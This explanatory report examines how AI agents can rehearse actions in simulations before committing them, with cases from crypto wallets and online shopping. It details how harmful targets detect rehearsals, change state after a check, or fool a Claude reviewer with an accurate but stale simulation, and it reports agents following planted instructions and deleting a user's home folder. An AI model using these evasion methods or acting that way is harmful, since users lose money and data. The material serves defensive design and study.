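Repeating a rehearsal seems an obvious way to make its result more reliable. If a harmful target has a 60% chance of passing each trial, and the trials are independent, it has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of passing five in a row. After five passes, the risk that the target is harmful is then about 0.2%.

Assuming that trials are independent is reasonable when chance decides the result, as with a contract that pays out at random, but poor when the target can detect a rehearsal. If 60% of harmful targets detect the first rehearsal by a telltale feature, and the next four trials share that feature, the same 60% will pass all five. More trials with that feature will leave the miss rate at 60%.

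Many cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a share *r* of harmful targets recognises every trial, and each of the others passes any one trial with probability *m*. After *n* trials, the share that has passed them all is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*ⁿ.

If *r* is 50% and *m* is 20%, one trial misses 60% of harmful targets and five trials miss just over 50%. More trials soon eliminate nearly all the misses due to *m*, but not those due to *r*. If each trial instead had an independent 60% chance of missing a harmful target, five trials would miss only 8%. The agent can't tell from the first trial alone which situation it faces.

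Repeating trials also rejects more honest targets. If honest targets fail independently 3% of the time, and the agent refuses any target that fails once, five trials reject about 14% of them. If recognition keeps the miss rate at 60%, the risk among targets that pass all five trials is about 1.4%, slightly more than the 1.2% after one trial, even though the agent has done five times the work.

An agent gains much less from asking three models to review one simulation than from running a second check that would fail for a different reason. Kirat and colleagues ran such a check when they compared sandboxes with physical hardware. An agent might compare the page it received with the one an ordinary browser receives, or read the contract's code.

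### Why agents should rehearse anyway

Many agent failures involve no adversary. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 130 of them, one cause was a wrong action by the model, and in 21 the model followed instructions an attacker had planted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. People choose which incidents to report, so these counts are not rates, but mistakes are clearly a large part of the problem.

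A mistake has the same effect in a rehearsal as in a real run. A command that deletes the home folder would also delete the copy of it, and the deletion would be hard to overlook in the list of changes. Prevention matters because the damage is often permanent. Where the reports recorded whether the user could recover the files, 40% of cases involved data that was lost for good or secrets that had already leaked.

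The alternatives to rehearsal are also weak. One is to ask the user about each command, but people tire of this. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. Over 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's attention an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed about as many tasks either way. Another alternative is to block commands by their wording. Rashidi's review cites a test of 1,709 such blocklists in which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A rehearsal checks a command's effects, so rewording the command doesn't get around it.

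Attackers often fail to adapt to rehearsals, as with the phishing kits that had no evasion and the honeypot tokens that blocked even an immediate sale. Those who do adapt have to build and maintain their checks, and strict checks turn away some victims. If agents didn't rehearse, attackers would avoid both the extra work and the lost victims.

### How a pass can make things worse

A pass can increase expected losses if it leads the agent or its user to take larger risks. Suppose a user normally limits purchases from unknown shops to $40. At a 2% risk of losing the money, the expected loss is 80 cents per purchase. If the user raises the limit to $100 for shops that pass a rehearsal, and 60% of harmful shops pass, the expected loss rises to about $1.25, even though each purchase is less likely to lose the money. If only 5% of harmful shops passed, the expected loss at the $100 limit would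 be about 10 cents. A pass can justify a higher limit, but only in proportion to how much it lowers the risk.

Agents can also stop checking after a rehearsal finds no problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a recorded run in which an agent received a forecast of zero risk and carried out its plan without further checks. In another experiment, they replaced the forecasts with the results of running each action in a sandbox. The model's safety score was 84.7 with sandbox results and 85.1 with forecasts, so more reliable evidence about single steps did not make whole tasks safer. A sequence of actions can break a rule even if each step looks harmless by itself, and after rehearsing one step, the agent still has to decide what to do next.

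A pass is even weaker evidence of safety because attackers can rehearse too. Anyone who can submit a program to a public sandbox or install a popular wallet can check whether an attack passes before using it. Attacks that fail may never reach a victim, so the harmful targets an agent meets would then pass more often than the ones the rehearsal's developers tested it on.

Suppose the makers of a rehearsal measure that 5% of harmful targets pass, but half of the harmful targets in circulation come from attackers who use only what passes. The true value of *q* is then 52.5%, and the risk after a pass is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The rehearsal may work exactly as it did in the laboratory, so its makers can detect the change only by counting the targets that passed and later did harm.

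## Making the real action conform to the rehearsed one

Even when an agent doesn't trust a preview as a prediction, it can turn the previewed result into a post-condition and send it along with the action. A blockchain can easily enforce this post-condition because its transactions are atomic, meaning that either all of a transaction's effects take place or none do.

### A limit on one trade

The most familiar post-condition is the minimum output on a token swap. Uniswap's *Swaps* explains that the trade reverts if it would return fewer tokens than the minimum. A user who wants a fixed number of tokens can instead set the most they will pay. A trade is also canceled if it waits past its deadline.

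In the earlier exchange example, the preview showed 1,980 tokens for 1 ether, but another purchase went through first and the user received 1,638. If the user had accepted a shortfall of at most 1%, the minimum would have been about 1,960 tokens and the trade would have reverted, whether or not the other buyer was an attacker. The margin has to be wide enough that ordinary price movements don't cancel honest trades, but if it is too wide, somebody who trades first can take most of it.

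The protection also depends on how the limit is set. In March 2026 a user of the lending service Aave exchanged $50.4 million of tokens for about $36,000 of another token. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026), the trading service CoW Swap had collected several quotes for the order. The best would have returned $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90%. CoW Swap's verification system rejected the better quotes because of an outdated gas limit, and the only quote that passed was 150 to 200 times worse. CoW Swap used that quote to set the order's limit price, so the limit permitted the trade.

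An agent misled by an attacker may also set the minimum output to zero. And the minimum covers only one asset in one trade, so it would not stop the same transaction from giving a stranger permission to spend the user's other tokens.

### Conditions on the whole transaction

Stacks, a blockchain whose currency is STX, enforces conditions on everything a transaction sends. In an example from the documentation, a user enters 5 STX on a donation page, and the page adds a condition that exactly 5 STX leave the account. The contract tries to take 100 instead, so the network aborts the transaction. The contract can't change the condition, because it is part of what the user signed.

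By default, Stacks also forbids any transfer that the conditions don't mention. This is impractical for trades in which contracts pass assets among themselves, so a newer mode applies the rule only to the signer's own account.

Stacks' *Post-conditions* warns that the conditions cover what somebody sends but cannot guarantee who receives it. An agent buying a digital ticket could require that the seller's contract send the ticket, but could not require that the agent receive it. The website's developer usually writes the conditions, and a hostile developer could write loose ones and hope nobody reads them in the wallet. An agent should therefore derive its own conditions from the user's request.

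Solana has no such rule built in, but a wallet can add calls to Lighthouse, a program that tests the state of the chain. Suppose a preview shows a token balance falling from 100 to 90. The wallet adds a final instruction that requires a balance of 90. If the live run takes all 100 tokens, that instruction fails, which makes the whole transaction fail. The Phantom wallet implements the remedy Berger announced in this way.

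Phantom tells developers that these checks can also stop transactions that would otherwise have succeeded. If the preview shows a final balance of 90 tokens and somebody then sends the user 5 more, the final balance is 95, and a check for exactly 90 cancels a harmless transaction. A check for at least 90 would let it through.

Developers proposed similar protections for Ethereum after the Bybit theft, in which the signers approved a different transaction from the one on their screens. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* suggests that users sign a plain description together with the transaction's data. The contract then regenerates the description from the data and rejects the signature if it doesn't match the one the user signed. A hacked website would have to show either an accurate description, which the signers could refuse to sign, or a false one, which the contract would reject.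 Critics replied that a short description can leave out important details, and that translations into other languages would cause problems.

*Enforceable Descriptive Operation Layer (against Bybit-like hacks)* argues for securing a transaction's effects as well as its input. The user would sign a list of critical operations, such as a transfer or a change of the controlling program, and the contract would revert the transaction if any other operation on its watch list occurred. Its author, who was advising a project that has AI build transactions from users' prompts, called that approach "wildly dangerous" without a better way to sign.

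Both ideas work only if each application's developers adopt them, and a thief writing a malicious contract has no reason to. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft created on the day of the Bybit theft, would change Ethereum itself. After a transaction's main part has run, a read-only check could inspect every net change to balances, contract code and nearly all stored values. If the check failed, the network would discard those effects but keep the fee, so that attackers couldn't make it do large amounts of work without paying.

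In the discussion of *EIP-7906*, its supporters explain that a wallet can't do this alone. Its contract can check that its token balances are intact, but to prove that nothing else happened, it would have to look up every permission for every token and every address. A service that checks transactions before forwarding them isn't enough either, since an attacker who obtains the signed transaction can submit it elsewhere. One participant warned that a strict list of permitted changes could cancel legitimate trades, because some exchanges set the route at the last moment.

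Forshtat and colleagues want developers to treat an incomplete check as no better than none. Even a complete check can fail if it compares the result with a price read at the end, because the transaction may already have moved that price. The reference values should therefore be fixed when the user signs. These checks also don't cover other transactions. A contract that received permission last month to spend tokens can use it tomorrow in a transaction that has no such check.

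Sometimes the attacker wants the transaction to be cancelled. *On Identifying Sound Conditions for Frontrunning Resistance* (Holler, Dübler and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting contract that accepts one candidate per identifier. Someone who sees a pending nomination can register a dummy under the same identifier first, so the real nomination fails. A post-condition may protect the nominator's money, but it won't put the candidate on the ballot. In 287 professional audits, Holler and colleagues found that 55% of 393 front-running flaws gave the attacker no immediate financial gain. They therefore derive conditions for interacting with a contract safely from its code.

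### Checking that the tested path still applies

*TxT* (Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli, 2023) describes a system that tests a transaction and then monitors whether a live run would still follow the same path. The user submits the transaction to a special Ethereum node with a fee so low that the rest of the network rejects it. The node executes it on the current state and shows the resulting balances. If the user likes the result, they send the same transaction to the real network.

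TxT guarantees the result only if the transaction reads nothing that varies independently of the contract, such as the block's number or an uninvolved account's balance. The test must also not have expired. A test made at block *b* expires by block *B* if another account has sent a transaction to the same contract at some block *b*′, where

*b* < *b*′ ≤ *B*.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced 37 catalogued weaknesses in smart contracts, and TxT revealed suspicious behaviour in 31 of them. Thirteen other tools together covered 15, by their developers' accounts. TxT doesn't need to recognise a flaw, because the user judges the outcome.

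They also analysed 1.3 billion past transactions and report that TxT can handle 96.5% of them. That figure includes about 10% for which TxT only warns of a possible weakness. The share that meets the condition on what a transaction may read is 86.27%.

No test expired within a minute for 93.2% of accounts, but this percentage gives a busy exchange the same weight as an address that hardly anyone uses. Expiry may be more common for agents that trade, since they will mostly deal with busy contracts.

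The expiry rule also has a gap, because it considers only transactions sent directly to the contract the user calls. If that contract relies on another, such as a trading pool, somebody can change the pool by a different route and TxT will still treat the test as valid. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many contracts that call others. Even where it holds, TxT only informs the user. The state can still change after the user submits the live transaction, and nothing in that transaction will stop it.

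### Deriving conditions from a policy

Some services already turn simulated values into conditions that the live run must meet. LI.FI's *Simulation and guards* notes that such a check "cannot fail in the simulation that set its bound", so it fails only if the chain has since moved past that bound. The check keeps the live run close to the preview but doesn't establish that the previewed result was acceptable.

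*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, September 2026) adds that step. It describes a guard, a program that stands between an AI agent and the key to its wallet. The agent proposes transactions but can't sign them. The guard is designed for an attacker who may have misled the agent into proposing anything, and who can read pending transactions and change contracts before they run. The guard handles each proposal as follows.

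1. It simulates the proposal on a copy of the chain and records the effects on the wallet.
2. It refuses if the effects break a fixed rule. Money may go to ordinary accounts only if they are approved payees, no untrusted contract may keep permission to spend tokens, the wallet must keep ownership of its contracts, and tokens without a known price may not move.
3. It uses a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to find out whether any plausible set of prices would make the loss too large. If so, it refuses.
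4. It turns the simulated effects into post-conditions. The wallet may not pay out more than in the simulation, and must receive at least 99% as much.
5. It asks the solver whether any result within those bounds could break the loss policy. If so, it removes the 1% tolerance and tries again, and if that fails too, it refuses.
6. It signs the transaction together with the post-conditions, which the wallet's own contract enforces.

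The loss policy needs a definition of loss that doesn't count legitimate payments. Let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's holding of asset *a*, *p*ₐ its price, and *π*ₐ the amount that approved payees receive. The unexplained loss *L* and the value sent out *V* are

*L* = −Σ Δₐ*p*ₐ − Σ *π*ₐ*p*ₐ and

*V* = Σ [max(−Δₐ, 0) − *π*ₐ]*p*ₐ.

The policy requires *L* ≤ *sV* + *f* and *W* + *L* ≤ *W*ₘₐₓ, where *W* is the loss so far in the session. In the experiments, *s* was 3%, *f* was $25 and the session budget *W*ₘₐₓ was $5,000. Prices could be off by 0.5% in either direction.

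Suppose the agent swaps $10,000 in a dollar-backed token for ether worth $9,900. At the least favourable prices, the loss is about $200, which is below the policy's limit of about $327. If only 99% of the ether arrives, the worst loss rises to about $298, which is still within the limit, so the guard can sign with the tolerance in place.

The theorem says that if the solver has proved the policy for every result within the bounds, and the transaction completes, then the actual result satisfies the policy. Writing *c* for the lower bounds on the balance changes, the solver has to prove that for all prices in the permitted range and all Δ ≥ *c*,

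*L*(Δ, *p*) ≤ *sV*(*c*, *p*) + *f* and *W* + *L*(Δ, *p*) ≤ *W*ₘₐₓ.

The wallet reverts unless Δ ≥ *c*, so any transaction that completes falls within the range the solver covered, regardless of what changed after the simulation. By the same reasoning, the guarantee should hold against a contract that detected the simulation, although none of the tested attacks did this.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that the solver doesn't check. The guard must work correctly and keep sole control of the key. The wallet's contract must enforce the conditions, the tokens must report balances accurately, and real prices must lie within the assumed range. The policy must also match what the owner wants. The guarantee doesn't cover collectibles or messages signed outside a transaction. Some fixed rules, such as the one on ether payments made inside a contract call, apply only to the simulation, so a contract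 could break them in the live run.

### A payment that arrives short

One attack in Ghosh's tests shows why checking only the wallet's own balance isn't enough. The agent pays an approved payee in a token whose owner can charge a fee on transfers. The fee is zero during the check, but the owner raises it to between 30% and 90% before the live run.

If the agent pays 1,000 tokens and the fee is 70%, the wallet sends exactly 1,000, as in the simulation, but the payee receives 300 and the attacker collects 700. Setting a minimum or maximum on the wallet's balance therefore doesn't detect the attack. Across ten variants of the attack, the payee would have received 10% to 70% of the payment.

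The full system also checks the payee's balance and requires it to rise by the simulated amount, so all ten payments reverted. A version without this receipt check let all ten through. The first draft of the system had a related flaw. It counted the amount the agent meant to pay as a legitimate payment even when part of it went elsewhere. An independent audit found the flaw, and Ghosh added this attack to measure it.

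### Results on 260 scenarios

The test suite contains 140 harmful scenarios in 14 families and 120 harmless ones in 12 families. Ghosh compared the guard with two simpler checks and defined harm by where money or ownership ended up, rather than by whether the policy had flagged it.

| Defence | Attacks prevented | Harmless tasks completed | Total attacker gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 140 | 120 of 120 | $12.18 million |
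| Simulation and policy, no post-conditions | 81 (57.9%) | 117 | $855,000 |
| List of approved contracts and payees | 100 (71.4%) | 100 | $558,000 |
| Full system without receipt checks | 121 (86.4%) | 117 | $80,000 |
| Full system | 131 (93.6%) | 117 | $42,000 |

Fifty scenarios involved state drift, and simulation alone missed all of them. The list of approved contracts missed 40, because those attacks used contracts on the list. With the full system, no attacker gained anything from drift. Forty of the transactions reverted. In the other ten, an attacker who had read the post-conditions found no profitable trade that would satisfy them, so the transactions went through normally.

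That last result depends on the trading fees and the 1% tolerance. An attacker who knows the bounds can generally take up to about the full tolerance, which is $1,000 on a trade that should return $100,000.

All nine failures came from one type of attack. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps on a pool that paid slightly too little, losing about 1.8% each time, which is within the 3% the policy allows. The session budget stopped the losses at $4,530 to $4,760 per scenario, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a defence. But each new session gets a new budget, so a patient attacker could start again.

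The budget also blocks some harmless transactions because it counts ordinary trading costs as losses. In five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, it refused 9 of the 200, after 23 to 31 transactions in a session. The three refusals among the 120 harmless scenarios had a different cause. These were large swaps that actually cost 2.2% to 2.6%, which is within the limit, but the guard also had to allow for the worst prices in its range.

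The checks added a median of 41,100 gas, or 46%, to each transaction. With ether at $2,500, the extra gas costs between 10 cents and $3, depending on how busy the network is. The guard's decision took about 0.16 seconds, which is negligible for an agent whose model takes several seconds to respond.

Ghosh cautions that he designed both the guard and the attacks, so 93.6% is not an estimate of how well the guard would work in practice. He used simplified contracts and didn't replay real thefts or measure how often real transactions drift. The results for each type of attack are more useful than the total, which depends on how many attacks of each type he included. The strongest evidence is the comparison between simulation with and without post-conditions, since both faced the same drift attacks and only the version with post-conditions stopped them.

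### A clean simulation in front of a reviewer

Ghosh also had a language model, Anthropic's Claude, review the transactions in 120 of the scenarios. Claude saw the user's task and the proposed calls, and in a second version it also saw the simulated effects. It prevented 58.3% of the attacks in each version, but the set of attacks it prevented differed between the two.

In one family of attacks, the attacker controls an upgradeable pool and replaces its program after the check. The model approved this attack in two of five cases without a simulation and in all five with one. The simulation had run before the replacement, so it accurately showed a normal trade, and this seems to have led the model to approve the attack more often. In another family, the simulation exposed a fake pool that paid out almost nothing, and the model went from catching one of five cases to catching all five.

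Five cases per family is a small sample, and another model or prompt might give different results. Still, these cases suggest that agent designers should tell reviewers who receive a simulation which later changes it can't cover, such as an owner replacing the contract.

The model detected some risks that the guard doesn't check for. Without a simulation, it refused all five large swaps whose minimum output was zero, before anyone had attacked them. A reviewer that judges whether a transaction is sensible can therefore complement a guard that limits the transaction's effects.

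### When nothing can cancel the action

A mail server can't recall a message sent to the wrong recipient, and an ordinary shop won't cancel an order just because the agent's post-condition failed. Some protections still work during the live run if a third party enforces them. In the kettle example, a payment card with a $40 limit would block the $55 charge, and a single-use card would block the second month's subscription payment. But like the conditions on Stacks, these cards only restrict what leaves the account and can't ensure that a kettle arrives.

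An agent can also stage an action by preparing it in a form it can abandon, then committing to it separately. It can write an email as a draft, inspect the real recipients and attachments, and send that same draft. A mail system that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes gives the user time to stop a mistake. Staging works best when the final step releases exactly what the agent inspected, as when YoloFS keeps the files that a command has already produced. A seller's promise to hold a price serves the same purpose in a shop, though a dishonest seller can break it. Drafting an email offers no protection once the message has gone.

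### Undo and escrow

*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions by how far they can be reversed. Clearing an unsent draft leaves no trace. A mistaken notification stays sent, but a second message can compensate by correcting it. A completed financial settlement may be irreversible. The proposed interface clearly marks such steps to avoid "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

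*Revisable by Design* (2026) links this classification to the saga, a database pattern from 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating step. For example, if a trip's hotel booking fails, the agent cancels the flight it has already booked. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that work this way, including STRATUS, which keeps a stack of executed actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. The agent should leave irreversible steps until last, when fewer of the remaining steps can fail.

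Saved states make it easier to undo actions within a system that the operator controls. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the environment and the agent's own context to an earlier point, and lets the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt, but it can't remove an email from the inbox of someone outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments. Most of the systems don't record which information led to which actions, so if a piece of information turns out to be false, nobody knows what to reverse.

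Before relying on an undo, an agent needs to know who can perform it, at what cost and until when. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol's hints can mark a tool as destructive but don't supply these details. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit permission for any action that has no compensating action. It also warns that reversing one agent's work becomes difficult when other agents have acted since.

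Who performs the undo matters most when the environment is hostile. A refund policy gives the agent little protection if the shop that cheated it decides whether to honour the policy. An undo also cannot make a recipient forget a password.

Escrow gives that decision to a third party, who holds the payment until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived and returns it if they haven't. This limits the loss from a seller who never delivers. It fails if the third party is dishonest, or if the seller chooses a fake escrow service and the agent accepts it. It also fails if a defect appears after the buyer has confirmed delivery, because the money has already been released. The agent has therefore only moved its check from the order to the delivery.

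### Asking a person

ForkLog reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin recommends that users state what they want, see a simulation of the consequences, and then press "OK" or "Cancel". He also suggests spending limits and requiring several signatures. Confirmation can stop an agent that has misunderstood its task, because the user knows what the task was.

Asking the user to confirm works less well as a barrier against disaster. Before the $50.4 million trade on Aave, the user saw a warning of a 99.9% price impact and ticked a box on a phone to accept a possible total loss. CoW Swap conceded that a checkbox is "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M", according to The Block. After the trade, Aave began blocking trades with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns off the protection in settings.

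The price can change between approval and payment, so the agent should ask the person to approve limits, such as a specific seller and a maximum total. It should then pass those limits to whatever enforces them in the live run.

### Small payments and rising stakes

An agent can start with a small real purchase instead of rehearsing on a copy. If it orders a $10 cable before a $400 laptop and the cable never arrives, it has lost only $10. But a dishonest seller can pass this test without recognising it, by delivering every small order and stealing the payment only when an order is large enough to be worth it.

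Suppose the agent doubles its limit after each successful delivery, from $10 to $20 and so on up to $320. A shop that fills the first five orders and keeps the sixth payment has sold $310 worth of goods honestly in order to take $320. If the limit had stayed at $40, the agent could have lost at most $40 on the sixth order. The next payment must still be an amount the user can afford to lose, however good the shop's record.

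The limit must also cover orders that haven't arrived yet. An agent that spends $40 a day at a shop with a one-week delivery time will have paid $280 before it learns whether the first parcel is coming.

A cap for each seller doesn't help much if one thief runs many shops, and a cap for each session lets the thief wait for the next one. A monthly cap on all payments to unfamiliar sellers avoids both problems if the bank or card issuer enforces it and the agent can't raise it. With a cap of $200, the agent can lose at most $200 a month to such sellers, however many of its rehearsals were misleading. The cap will also block some legitimate purchases, and the user still needs other protection for passwords and private files, which a spending limit doesn't cover.
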